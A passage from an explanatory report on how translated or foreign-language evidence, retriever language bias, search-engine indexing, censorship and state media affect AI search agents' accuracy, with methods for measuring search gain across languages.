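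Lu and colleagues turned this collection into Cross-lingual BrowseComp-Plus (XBCP) by using GPT-5.4 to translate most of the evidence documents into Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Spanish, Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. One twelfth of the evidence stayed in English for comparison. The questions, the expected answers and the roughly 95,000 distractors are all in English. In the main version, all the evidence for a question is in one language, with 69 or 70 questions per language. Another version assigns each evidence document to one of the 12 languages at random.

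Four agents searched the collection with different retrievers. BM25, the oldest, ranks documents by the words they share with the query. The others are dense retrievers, which convert the query and each document into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so they can in principle match an English query to a Korean page. These are the results with the best retriever, Qwen3-Embedding-8B:

| Agent | Accuracy, English evidence | Accuracy, translated | Evidence recall, English | Evidence recall, translated | Citation precision, English | Citation precision, translated |
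|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.7% | 42.3% | 72.8% | 53.8% | 85.8% | 70.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 38.6% | 18.0% | 43.1% | 26.7% | 72.4% | 61.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 38.1% | 15.2% | 48.2% | 28.9% | 50.9% | 26.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 32.9% | 11.9% | 42.9% | 24.0% | 66.3% | 42.6% |

Evidence recall is the share of the evidence documents that turned up in any of the agent's searches. Citation precision is the share of the agent's citations that point to real evidence.

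All four agents lost between 20 and 23 points of accuracy. They searched more often than before, but this didn't make up the loss. GPT-OSS-20B got 15.2% of questions right on translated evidence, using high reasoning effort and about 29 searches per question. It reached the same accuracy on English evidence with low reasoning effort and only two searches per question.

When the documents for each question were in several languages instead of one, three of the agents scored about the same, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 6.5 points higher. This may be because at least one document per question was then likely to be in a language the retriever handled well. Lu and colleagues ran each combination only once, so small differences may be due to chance, but the losses of 20 points or more are too large and consistent to be explained that way.

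### Finding the evidence or using it

An agent can lose accuracy on translated evidence because it doesn't find the documents or because it doesn't understand them. To separate the two, Lu and colleagues gave three of the agents all the evidence documents directly, with no searching:

| Agent | Searching, English evidence | Searching, translated | Given the evidence, English | Given the evidence, translated |
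|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 38.6% | 18.0% | 93.9% | 89.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 38.1% | 15.2% | 94.7% | 85.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 32.9% | 11.9% | 90.4% | 77.6% |

Translation lowered GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy by 22.9 points when it searched and by 9.4 points when it was given the evidence. The second figure overstates how much poor reading contributed to the first, because an agent can only misread documents it has found. A better estimate treats search accuracy as the chance of finding the evidence multiplied by the chance of using it correctly. If translation had affected only the use of evidence, search accuracy would have fallen from 38.1% to 38.1 × 85.3/94.7, or 34.3%. That accounts for about 4 of the 23 points, and the failure to find documents accounts for the other 19. By the same calculation, worse use of evidence accounts for about 5 of the 21 points lost by GPT-OSS-20B and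 2 of the 21 lost by Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

The estimate assumes that an agent uses documents equally well whether it finds them itself or receives them in a prepared set. During a search, a Zulu page appears among English distractors, and the agent may pass over it. Some of the loss attributed to finding evidence may therefore come from failing to recognise it. Lu and colleagues didn't run this test on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so how its loss divides is unknown.

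Translating the question and the instructions into the language of the evidence removed the mismatch but lowered accuracy further, from 85.3% to 79.9% for GPT-OSS-120B and from 77.6% to 71.7% for GPT-OSS-20B. These two models seem to follow a task better in English even when the evidence is in another language. The result may not apply to models with more training in other languages, and any errors in the translated questions would also lower the scores.

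### Retrievers that favour the language of the question

Most of the loss in accuracy comes from finding the evidence, so the choice of retriever matters a great deal, partly because retrievers rank documents in some languages above those in others.

Jang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *MLAIRE*, measured this preference in 33 retrievers. They put the same passage into a collection in several languages and counted how often a retriever ranked the version in the question's language above the translations. The table sets their results on one dataset, XQuAD, beside the evidence recall of GPT-OSS-120B on XBCP:

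| Retriever | Prefers the question's language | Recall, English evidence | Recall, translated | Share of recall kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 73.9% | 45.6% | 28.5% | 63% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 76.5% | 48.2% | 28.9% | 60% |
| Arctic-Embed-L-2.0 | 78.6% | 43.7% | 24.4% | 56% |
| BM25 | 98.8% | 31.2% | 8.2% | 26% |
| Multilingual-E5-large | 99.9% | 25.3% | 6.6% | 26% |

BM25 and Multilingual-E5-large, which almost always chose documents in the question's language, lost about three quarters of their recall. With E5, the agent found 34% of the evidence when the documents had stayed in English and 1.5% when they were in Chinese. BM25 fails because an English query and a Chinese page share hardly any words. E5 is a dense retriever and could in principle match them. Jang and colleagues suggest that it fails because its developers trained it on questions and passages in the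 same language, while the Qwen3 retrievers also learned from pairs in different languages. They haven't tested this by changing the training data alone.

XBCP is especially hard for such retrievers because its distractors are in English, like the questions. A retriever that prefers English will fill its top results with distractors. A Thai speaker searching Thai pages in Thai doesn't have this problem, and a preference for the question's language would probably help. The 20-point losses therefore apply to English questions whose answers are on pages in another language, and shouldn't be read as the loss when the question and the pages are both in that language.

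Some retrievers may also favour English regardless of the question's language. *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion* (2026) reports that English documents get nearly the highest possible preference scores before correction, often higher than documents in the question's language. English documents may contain the answer more often, which would raise those scores without any bias. The MLAIRE test avoids this problem because every version of a passage has the same content. On that test, however, Qwen3-Embedding-8B preferred the English version for only 53% of English questions, but the Romanian version for 98% of Romanian questions.

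### Differences between evidence languages

These are the results by language for two agents using Qwen3-Embedding-8B:

| Evidence language | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, searching | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, searching | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, given the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 71.4% | 42.9% | 92.9% |
| German | 58.0% | 27.5% | 94.2% |
| Portuguese | 56.5% | 23.2% | 95.7% |
| Chinese | 51.4% | 15.7% | 91.4% |
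| French | 50.7% | 26.1% | 97.1% |
| Korean | 42.0% | 10.1% | 85.5% |
| Spanish | 42.0% | 21.7% | 89.9% |
| Swahili | 34.8% | 17.4% | 89.9% |
| Wolof | 31.9% | 14.5% | 87.0% |
| Yoruba | 24.6% | 7.2% | 94.2% |
| Zulu | 23.2% | 4.3% | 78.3% |
| Japanese | 20.3% | 4.3% | 73.9% |

Each language has a different set of about 69 questions, which gives a standard error of around 5 or 6 points, so the order of languages ranked next to each other could easily be due to chance. The gap between German and Japanese is much too large to be chance.

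Lu and colleagues conclude that models do worse in African languages mainly because retrievers fail to find the documents. The results for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B support this, since it averaged 87% on the four African languages when given the evidence, compared with 90% on the other translated languages. GPT-OSS-20B averaged 70% and 80% respectively, so smaller models may also have trouble reading the African languages.

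Japanese did as badly as Zulu, though it has far more text online. One possible reason is the way names were translated. GPT-5.4 was prompted to translate proper nouns too, so a foreign name would normally end up in katakana, the Japanese script for foreign words. Several English spellings can produce the same katakana, which makes the name harder to match with an English query and to turn back into English for the answer. The Japanese questions may also be harder. Running the same 69 questions with their original English documents would show whether they are.

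### What translated pages leave out

Experts compared 200 translated documents per language with the originals and rated their accuracy. Average ratings ranged from 4.1 out of 5 for Zulu to 4.9 for Portuguese. Translations that average above 4 can still contain a few wrong names or dates, and one such error may make a question unanswerable.

Even perfect translations would differ from the pages people write in Yoruba or Korean. Local writers use nicknames, abbreviations and several spellings of the same name, and they assume knowledge that an English page would explain. They also write about different topics. XBCP keeps BrowseComp's topics and has as many documents in Wolof as in German. It can therefore measure how well an agent handles Wolof text, but not whether the Wolof web contains the answer or whether a search engine has indexed it.

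### CocoonBench: evidence under names in different languages

In XBCP, the agent doesn't have to choose a search language, because a good retriever can find a German document from an English query. The choice of language matters more on the live web. *COCOONBENCH* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests that choice with 200 tasks built using Wikidata, a free database that links people, places and things and lists their names in various languages.

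Each task has at least two clues, all of which are needed to narrow the possible answers to one. Each clue connects to the answer through entities that the question describes but doesn't name. In a saved copy of Wikidata, these entities have no usable English or Chinese name, and no single language has names for all of them. Four fifths of the tasks need two languages, most often Lithuanian and Russian, and the rest need more.

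A simplified version of one task says that a church named after the Archangel Gabriel is in a certain town, and that a hieromonk (a monk who is also a priest) was born in a village belonging to the same town. It asks which country the town is in. An agent could solve it like this:

1. Search in French for the church. Wikidata has its name as *église Saint-Gabriel de Čelinac*, which gives the town, Čelinac.
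2. Search in Serbian for the hieromonk. He is Iguman Antonije, born in the village of Grabovac.
3. Check that Grabovac belongs to Čelinac, so that both clues lead to the same town.
4. Look up the country, which is Bosnia and Herzegovina.

French counts as necessary here only because Wikidata has a usable name for the church in French but not in Serbian. Local pages about a church in Bosnia very probably exist, and an agent that found one could answer correctly without using French.

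Zeng and colleagues tried to remove tasks with shortcuts like this. They ran prepared queries in one language at a time and discarded any task whose answer appeared in the titles, snippets or URLs of the search results. But an agent can also open the pages and search again.

Another task is a better example of why searching in two languages can help. The goal is to find the modern name of the settlement from which a Soviet labour camp was run, and one clue is a vet and former mayor who died there. A Latvian search identifies him as Teodors Ermansons and names the camp, Vyatlag. A Russian search for Vyatlag then finds that the administration moved to a settlement renamed Lesnoy in 1944. None of the prepared queries in Chinese, English, Latvian or Russian found Lesnoy on its own. Only 9 of 30 runs got this task right.

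### Scores and the language of the question

Zeng and colleagues asked every question in English, Chinese and a third language chosen from one of the clues. Ten models used the same tools with Google search and could take up to 1,000 turns per question. Average accuracy across the three versions ranged from 33.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 69.7% for Claude Opus 4.8.

No question language was best for every model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the largest gap between its best and worst language versions, at 11.5 points. Over all the models, accuracy in the third language was 1.7 points lower than in Chinese and 0.7 points higher than in English in matched runs, and both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

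### Did agents fail because they searched in the wrong languages?

Zeng and colleagues sorted the wrong answers by how far each run got. They counted a language as used if the agent wrote a query or opened a page in it.

| What happened | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Stayed in the question's language or fell back on English | 5.8% |
| Switched, but not to a language on the task's list | 22.2% |
| Used some of the listed languages but not all | 37.8% |
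| Used them all but missed part of the evidence | 32.3% |
| Came across the answer's page or a link to it, but still failed | 1.9% |

Runs that did not use every listed language accounted for 65.7% of the errors. Zeng and colleagues conclude that agents will switch languages but choose the wrong ones or stop too early.

The runs that gave right answers cast doubt on this explanation. Zeng and colleagues sorted them by the same rules, and the published shares imply that about 72% of them hadn't used all the listed languages either. The shares also imply that runs using all the listed languages were right about 52% of the time, compared with about 59% for the others. Missing a listed language therefore can't explain in general why some runs fail and others succeed. Some agents probably found the answer through pages in other languages, or read a French snippet returned by an English query,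 which doesn't count as using French.

The results for the question's language support the same conclusion. Asking in the third language raised the share of runs that used every listed language by 18 percentage points over Chinese and 15 over English, but accuracy hardly changed. Part of the increase is automatic, because agents tend to start searching in the question's language and the third language is often on the list.

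The choice of language may still matter. In a typical right run, 25% of the queries were in a listed language, compared with 14% in a typical wrong run. Among runs that used a listed language, the right ones also did so earlier, at the fourth search action instead of the sixth. This could mean that easier tasks lead agents to the right language sooner. Researchers could test this directly by telling the agent which languages to use. If accuracy then rose sharply, poor choice of language would be a cause of failure.

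A search in the right language can still fail if the agent uses the wrong form of a name. In *MARS*, Qi, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to choose which language's document collection to search and to look for exact words in it. When the model translated names itself, 32% of searches returned nothing, compared with 39% when it used an external translation. When the system instead took names from documents it had already found, the share of empty searches fell to 24%, and the share of exactly correct answers rose from 37.1% to 40.3%. The benefit may be smaller on the live web, because ordinary search engines tolerate spelling differences better than an exact search.

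### Which documents models cite

Once a model has the documents, their language can still affect which ones it cites. In *Linguistic Nepotism*, Ki, Carpuat and colleagues (2025) gave six open-weight models an English question, a set of relevant documents and a statement supported by one of them. They translated only that document and checked whether the model still cited it.

Every model did best when the document was in English. Llama 3.3 70B cited the right document 85.9% of the time in English, 77.4% in French and 67.3% in Swahili. Aya 23 8B, a model built to be multilingual, fell from 60.0% in English to 22.4% in Swahili. This probably explains some of the drop in citation precision on XBCP, where the distractors were in English too. But when GPT-OSS-120B cited no real evidence for a question on translated evidence, two thirds of the time it was because its searches hadn't found the document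 containing the answer.

Ki and colleagues found that when questions are in other languages, models tend to favour documents in the language of the question. They also criticise earlier ways of measuring preference. In *Investigating Language Preference of Multilingual RAG Systems* (2025), for example, a model answers the same question in eight languages, and a language counts as preferred if its answers resemble those in the other languages. Eight matching answers would score equally well whether they were right or wrong.

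### Right answers in the wrong language

A model that reads a foreign page may also reply in that page's language. *On the Consistency of Multilingual Context Utilization in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) counts these answers separately. Researchers gave two models, Aya and Llama, either no passage, one in the question's language or one in another language:

| Model and question language | No passage | Same language | Another language | Right, but in the wrong language |
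|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya, English | 47.9% | 70.4% | 32.7% | a further 30.8% |
| Aya, Portuguese | 40.5% | 72.3% | 50.1% | a further 7.4% |
| Llama, English | 48.5% | 65.7% | 38.8% | a further 15.9% |
| Llama, Portuguese | 27.3% | 53.7% | 33.7% | a further 6.1% |

When answers in the wrong language are marked incorrect, a foreign-language passage seems to make Aya 15 points worse on English questions than no passage. When correct answers count in any language, Aya got 63.5% right, nearly 16 points better than with no passage. Whether retrieval helped or hurt therefore depends entirely on the grading rule. For Portuguese questions, the foreign-language passage was much less useful than the Portuguese one even when correct answers counted in any language, so replying in the wrong language explains only part of that gap.

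Liu, Trenous and colleagues (2025), in *XRAG*, tested five models on questions about recent news. All five struggled to reply in the user's language when the user wrote in one language and the retrieved articles were all in another. When the articles were in several languages, the main difficulty was combining the facts in them.

XBCP's grader accepts an answer in any language, so wrong-language replies can't explain the losses on that test. A test for a real product should be stricter, since a Portuguese speaker may not be able to read a correct answer in Korean. Testers can record the content and the language of each answer separately. To find out what makes a model switch languages, they can translate the question, instructions, examples and passages one at a time. *Language Drift in Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes test sets in English, Chinese, Arabic and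 Russian built for this purpose.

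## Checking what the web and search engines offer in each language

Lu and colleagues translated the evidence themselves, so it existed in every language. On the live web it may not exist. When search adds little, researchers often blame "web quality", but that phrase covers at least five different problems, and a tester can check for each one. The checks need native questions whose writers recorded their source pages, as in MSQA. The last column uses invented numbers to show how many of 100 Thai questions have passed every check so far.

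| What to check | How | Questions left |
|---|---|---|
| A public page has the answer | Open the writer's source page, or have a fluent speaker look for another | 92 |
| Search engines index it | Search for the page's exact title on each engine | 66 |
| Censorship doesn't hide it | Repeat the search from another country and compare the sites listed | 65 |
| Automated readers can open it | Fetch the page with the agent's own tool | 54 |
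| The pages found are accurate | Compare the top ten results with the reference answer | 49 |

Here, gaps in the search engines' indexes account for 26 lost questions, more than the other four problems combined, so a different search engine would probably help more than a better model. The counts slightly overstate the losses, because an agent that can't reach the question writer's page may find the answer on another one.

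### How much each language has online

*Whose Facts Count?* (2026) estimates the table's shares of internet users from figures by the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. The shares of websites come from W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026). The last column gives the number of documents in FineWeb-2, a large collection of non-English web text for training models, as listed in *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open multilingual model.

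| Language | Internet users | Websites, August 2026 | Documents in FineWeb-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 25.9% | 49.5% | |
| Chinese | 19.4% | 1.3% | 578 million |
| Arabic | 5.2% | 0.6% | 58 million |
| Indonesian | 4.3% | 1.2% | 93 million |
| Japanese | | 4.9% | 376 million |
| Korean | | 0.9% | 58 million |

Hindi speakers are an estimated 4.8% of internet users, but Hindi doesn't appear in the W3Techs list, which includes languages used by as few as 0.1% of websites.

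The number of websites in Chinese is a poor guide to how much an agent could read in the language. Japanese has almost four times as many sites as Chinese, but FineWeb-2 contains about one and a half times as many Chinese documents as Japanese ones. W3Techs counts each site once, however many pages it has, and a good deal of Chinese writing is probably on a few very large platforms.

Page counts come from Common Crawl, an organisation that regularly copies a large part of the open web and lets anyone use the copies. FineWeb-2 is a filtered version of its data. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) reports that 40.6% of pages in a July 2026 crawl were mainly in English and 0.65% were mainly in Arabic. English had about 12 times as many pages per internet user as Arabic.

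These page counts also have errors. Common Crawl acknowledges that its data has always been biased towards English, and *M-GATE* (2026) warns that it probably undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts, such as Khmer and Tigrinya. The language detection program can identify only 160 languages. Common Crawl runs it only on ordinary web pages, not PDFs, so the health survey report that is the source of most of the Nigerian answers in *NaijaFacts* wouldn't count towards any language's share.

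Online coverage of recent events can be extremely scarce in small languages. *Infini-News* (2026) found that Common Crawl's news archive had ten thousand to a million times fewer articles in five small languages than in the largest ones, with some months having no articles in these small languages.

A language's share of the web is useful only as background, since one good page is enough to answer a factual question. Counting the unrelated sites that give the answer to each question is more informative.

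### Whether a search engine finds the page

Zhou and colleagues say Chinese information is scattered across sites such as Baidu Baike, the question-and-answer site Zhihu and government portals. They also say that names vary from site to site and that search engines often fail to index specialised pages. This is plausible, but they offer no measurements. Their first-page check used Baidu, Google and the Chinese version of Bing, so a record of which answers each engine found would have been useful.

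Some content is also on platforms with their own search, such as Weibo, a microblogging site, and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. An agent that uses only Google may never find a post there, even if people using the app can find it in seconds. Testers can check for this by recording which platform each source page is on and comparing accuracy between platforms.

A search can also fail because the query is too long. In *Missing Links* (2023), Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, measured how eight search platforms in China censor results. It kept its Baidu queries to 76 bytes (38 Chinese characters). On the platforms it tested, a longer query could produce an error or lose its ending without warning. Most BrowseComp-ZH questions have 60 to 90 characters, so a system that pasted the whole question into Baidu might lose between a third and more than half of the clues.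 The limit may have changed since 2023, and a commercial search service may have a different one, but checking takes only a minute.

### Pages that turn automated readers away

Citizen Lab's programs also ran into captchas, the puzzles that websites use to block bots. On Baidu, a person had to solve one every 24 hours for each browser session. On Sogou, another Chinese search engine, restarting the browser was enough to get past them. Douyin eventually returned no results for any query, even after someone had solved its captchas, so Citizen Lab had to stop testing it early.

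An agent that runs into a block like Douyin's could easily conclude that nothing exists on the subject. To catch this, a tester can include queries that always have results, such as the name of a large city. If those also return nothing, the platform is blocking the agent.

Publishers can also opt out of crawling. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, extracted 118 million state media articles from FineWeb-2 and its English counterpart, FineWeb. They separated outlets whose governments control the editorial line from editorially independent ones such as the BBC. In the English data, controlled outlets supplied 39% of state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the latest jump to publishers opting out, because the number of pages from independent outlets fell several-fold while the number from controlled outlets changed far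 less.

The size of the shift depends on how they labelled the outlets. They applied 2025 labels to every year, and the source database had just reclassified the US government's foreign broadcasters, including Voice of America, as controlled. With 2022 labels, the share rises from 33% to 82%. State media make up less than 1% of all the English pages.

A publisher that blocks Common Crawl may still allow search engines to crawl its site. Its articles would then be missing from open training data but available through search, which would increase the search gain on those articles.

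### Censored search results

Citizen Lab found over 60,000 rules that trigger censorship on the eight platforms. Some rules block all results. Others show only results from approved sites, which is harder to notice because the user still sees a list of links.

To measure how often this affects ordinary searches, Citizen Lab tested the names of 18,863 well-known people from Wikipedia in October 2022. Sogou censored 282 of them, Baidu 219 and Bing 189 (1.0% to 1.5%). Baidu had more rules than Bing, but Bing's political rules were broader and affected more results. Using an American search engine therefore doesn't necessarily avoid Chinese censorship, at least for searches from inside China, where Citizen Lab's Bing searches came from. In *Bada Bing, Bada Boom*, Citizen Lab found that Bing also left politically sensitive Chinese names out of its search suggestions in the United States and Canada.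 This doesn't show that an agent in Toronto would miss any pages, because suggestions are separate from search results.

Most of the censored names were political, but some were censored by accident, so political rules can also affect questions about subjects like classical music. Weibo restricted results for the Polish violinist Henryk Wieniawski because his name in Chinese contains the characters for Winnie, as in Winnie the Pooh, a nickname used to mock Xi Jinping. Bing also restricted results for an actress who shares Xi's surname.

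Even so, censorship of names probably has little effect on a test like BrowseComp-ZH, which is mostly about subjects such as film, art and geography. If each question depended on five names and 1.0% to 1.5% of names were censored, 5% to 7% of questions would involve a censored name, and the agent could still answer some of those. DeepSeek-R1's score fell by almost 16 points with search, so the fall must have had other causes too.

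To check a name, a tester can search for it from inside and outside China and compare the sites listed. One comparison isn't enough, because results vary between a platform's servers. Citizen Lab repeated each test twice more over three hours before counting a name as censored.

### False, planted and translated pages

Machine translation can spread one mistake across much of the web in a language with little online content. If a site translates an English article into Yoruba and garbles a name, and other sites copy the result, an agent will find several pages that agree on the wrong name. Small Wikipedia editions carry a similar risk because they may have few editors to notice an error.

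Li and colleagues cite an audit by Kreutzer and colleagues (2022) as evidence that web text in such languages is scarce and often poor. A tester can measure the problem directly by collecting the top ten results for each of 50 questions and asking a fluent speaker to mark the pages that read like machine translations. The speaker then compares names and dates with the original article, or with the source that a Wikipedia article cites. Pages with the same wording should count as one source.

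Governments supply an unusually large part of the web in some languages. These are the shares that Li and colleagues found in FineWeb-2:

| Language | State media's share of all pages | Part of that share from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Hausa | 7.0% | 2.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% |
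| Scottish Gaelic | 6.4% | 0% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |

The last column shows who runs the outlets, not how accurate they are. The controlled group includes both China's Xinhua and the US government-funded Radio Free Asia, which publishes in Uyghur, so the figure for Uyghur doesn't show whose version of events a model has read. In Nynorsk, Māori and Scottish Gaelic, all the state media pages come from independent broadcasters. A small language with a small web can still have a relatively large supply of professional journalism.

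State outlets account for only 0.2% of Chinese-language pages, but their wording is far more common in text on political subjects. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, cites a 2026 study in *Nature* of a widely used training dataset. Nearly a quarter of the dataset's content about Chinese political leaders and institutions overlapped substantially with the wording of state-coordinated media. Other sites often reprint state media articles, and Li and colleagues' count by web address would miss those copies.

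### Audits of chatbots in several languages

NewsGuard audits how often chatbots repeat false claims. In the latest audit, *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, Lin and Blachez (2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims that favour China. For each claim, they asked one neutral question and one that assumed the claim was true. The chatbots repeated the claims 24% of the time in English and 33% in Mandarin.

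With 220 answers per language, the standard error of that 9-point difference is about 4 points. The real uncertainty is larger, because there were only ten claims and chatbots may well make the same mistake on the same claim. Results for single chatbots are based on only 20 answers per language, so Meta AI's rates of 10% in English and 25% in Mandarin come from two and five false answers.

Lin and Blachez attribute the gap to the difference in sources, and some of their examples support this. When asked in English whether millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president, Mistral's chatbot found no credible evidence, but in Mandarin it answered yes and cited Xinhua. The Chinese sites of Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, appeared nine times in the Mandarin answers, while no Sputnik site appeared in the English ones.

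But ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's Pi did worse in English than in Mandarin, which a poor Mandarin web can't explain. The subject also mattered more than the language. The chatbots repeated 35% of the claims about Taiwan and 20% of those about the West. Lin and Blachez suggest that few international outlets cover local Taiwanese news, so state media dominate what is available. If so, good pages on that subject are scarce in English as well as Chinese.

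An older audit, NewsGuard's *January 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots Multilingual Edition* (2025), covered ten chatbots in seven languages. They failed more than half the time in Russian and Chinese. NewsGuard's *AI’s Multilingual Failure* (2025) reports that French had the lowest failure rate, at 34%. These figures count a refusal to answer as a failure, so they aren't comparable with the 2026 rates and don't show how many answers were false.

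Reliable pages can also outweigh unreliable ones in a chatbot's answers. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters worked with NewsGuard to test six chatbots with web access on 30 English questions about false claims from China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots debunked the claims about three quarters of the time and failed less often than the first page of ordinary search results. However, Claude's failed answers cited state-aligned sites more often than its successful ones.

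All these audits use claims that someone is actively spreading, so their failure rates are weak evidence about accuracy on questions such as when a museum opened, where nobody has a reason to plant a wrong answer.

### When one shortage lowers both scores

Training data and search results come largely from the same web, so a shortage of good pages can lower accuracy both with and without search. Suppose a model's accuracy rises from 45% without search to 90% with it in English, and from 15% to 60% in a language with fewer good pages. The gain is 45 points in both languages, so a tester who looked only at the gain would miss the shortage in the second.

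Web search should improve accuracy most for facts that appear on very few pages, if those pages are easy to find. A model is unlikely to memorise an opening date that only one official Māori page gives, but a search engine that indexes the page can find it. When a fact appears on thousands of pages, the model can probably answer correctly without search, so search adds little. A language with few web pages could therefore benefit greatly from search if those pages are accurate and well indexed.

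False content can also affect both scores. Li and colleagues describe a study by Waight and colleagues (2026) in which further training on Chinese state media made models more favourable to the Chinese government. But according to NPR, the political scientist Morgan Wack and other researchers found that fact-checking articles in a model's training data may greatly improve its answers about false claims. A chatbot that repeats a false claim may therefore have found it in a search or learned it in training, and you can't tell which from a list of cited pages. Asking the same question with search off would help to distinguish the two.

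### Does web quality cause the differences in search gain?

Most of the studies that blame the web didn't measure it:

| Study | What it measured about the web | Search on and off? |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Compared Wikipedia with state media as the source | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues (MSQA) | Looked for English evidence only | Yes |
| Zhou and colleagues (BrowseComp-ZH) | Nothing beyond the first-page check | Yes, but with different systems |
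| Lin and Blachez | Listed the sites that chatbots cited | No |

Chen and colleagues' suggestion that search engines index local sources poorly is thus still a guess. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports on NewsGuard results from before and after chatbots gained web access. Afterwards, they were more accurate on some prompts and more likely to spread falsehoods on others. But developers had also made them answer more questions instead of declining, so web access can't account for all of the change. NPR also describes a working paper by Wack that found more errors where reliable sources were sparse and questionable ones common. This links accuracy to the supply of good pages, but it doesn't show whether the shortage affected accuracy through search or through training.

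Li and colleagues' experiment comes closest to testing causation because it kept the models the same and changed only what they could retrieve. Four models answered 720 questions about which countries 251 disputed territories belong to. The researchers scored the English answers by whether they agreed with Wikipedia. Retrieving from Wikipedia improved the score in seven of eight comparisons and left it unchanged in the other. Retrieving from state media lowered the score in eight of 16 comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in six.

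Search can therefore help or hurt the same model, depending on the source. Wikipedia supplied both the best documents and the answer key, which makes this result less surprising. Territorial disputes are also a special case, and the four models, all from 2024, are long out of date.

When a question in Arabic, for example, drew on state media from an Arabic-speaking country, those outlets' English articles made the answers differ more between languages than their Arabic articles did. This goes against the idea that the problem lies in the smaller languages. Li and colleagues think it likely that the English articles, written for foreigners, are more slanted and that models adopt slanted views more readily in English, but they didn't measure how much each contributes.

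Other evidence also suggests that web quality doesn't fully explain the differences in accuracy between languages. Accuracy varied widely even in Lu and colleagues' translated collection, which contained the necessary pages in every language. The models in *LiveBrowseComp* also did better in Chinese than in English even though the Chinese web is scattered, but the Chinese questions were probably easier.

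A good page in a less widely used language can also help people who don't speak it. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy specialist at the University of Washington, told NPR about conspiracy theories that only a Turkish page had debunked. A chatbot found the page and explained it to him in English. This is an anecdote, but it shows why the amount of text in a language doesn't determine whether search will work.

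The five checks could make the causal claim testable. A tester would run one model with and without search on Thai and English questions, then look only at the questions that pass every check. If Thai accuracy with search is still far behind English on those questions, the model or the retriever is a more likely cause than the web. A better test would add the missing Thai pages to a private search index and run the failed questions again. If accuracy then rose to the English level, the missing pages would have been the cause.

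## Calculating the search gain and comparing it between languages

To compare Thai with English, a tester measures the search gain in each language and then checks whether the two gains really differ. The result can depend on how the tester calculates the gain, and some measurement errors are larger in one language than in another.

### Running the test

The two conditions should differ only in whether the model can search:

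1. Use one dated version of the model, with the same reasoning setting and the same limit on length.
2. Ask the same questions in both conditions, with the same instruction about guessing.
3. Run each condition at least three times, alternating between them over the same few days, because the web and the search engine change.
4. Save every search query and its language, every page the model opened and every run that failed.
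5. Don't tell the grader which answers came from search.

With search on, *LiveBrowseComp* allowed 256,000 tokens per question, including the pages the model read. Without search, MiniMax M2.5 could write at most 8,192 tokens and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 16,384. Some of the measured gain may therefore come from having more tokens for reasoning.

Several runs are needed because models generate text partly at random. A setting called temperature controls this randomness. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) advises against changing the temperature just to make the results steadier, and recommends asking each question several times instead.

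The log of queries shows how much of the Thai gain came from searching in English.

### Points gained or errors removed

Suppose a model gets these results (the figures are invented):

| | English | Thai |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book accuracy | 60% | 20% |
| Search-enabled accuracy | 90% | 60% |
| Search gain | 30 points | 40 points |
| Share of errors removed | 75% | 50% |

Search raises accuracy by more points in Thai (40) than in English (30), but it removes a larger share of the errors in English. This share is the search gain divided by the error rate without search, so it is 30/40 (75%) in English and 40/80 (50%) in Thai.

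The gain in points is the right measure for deciding where search is worth paying for. For every 10,000 questions, search adds 4,000 right answers in Thai and 3,000 in English. The share of errors removed is better for judging how well search makes up for gaps in the model's knowledge. The model already answers 60% of the English questions correctly without search, so English can gain at most 40 points, and comparing points alone understates how well search fills the gaps in English. Accuracy with search matters most to users, and a Thai speaker still gets a wrong answer four times as often as an English speaker.

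The share of errors that search removes is unreliable when a model makes few errors without it. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini Deep Research on 100 English medical exam questions. It scored 97% without search and 99% with it, so search removed two thirds of the errors, a difference of only two questions.

Faulty questions also distort this measure. If 5% of the reference answers are wrong and the model never matches them, search can fix at most 35 points of error in English and 75 in Thai. Search then removes 86% of the fixable errors in English and 53% in Thai, so the gap between the languages widens from 25 points to 32.

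Both measures also hide right answers that search turns into wrong ones. With 200 questions in each language, the results above could break down like this:

| | English | Thai |
|---|---|---|
| Right with and without search | 116 | 36 |
| Fixed by search | 64 | 84 |
| Spoiled by search | 4 | 4 |
| Wrong with and without search | 16 | 76 |

Of the questions the model answered correctly without search, it got 3% wrong with search in English and 10% in Thai. These percentages represent only four questions in each language, so the difference could be due to chance, but a larger test might show that it is real.

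### The uncertainty of one gain

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the score the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions. For accuracy p on n questions, it is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

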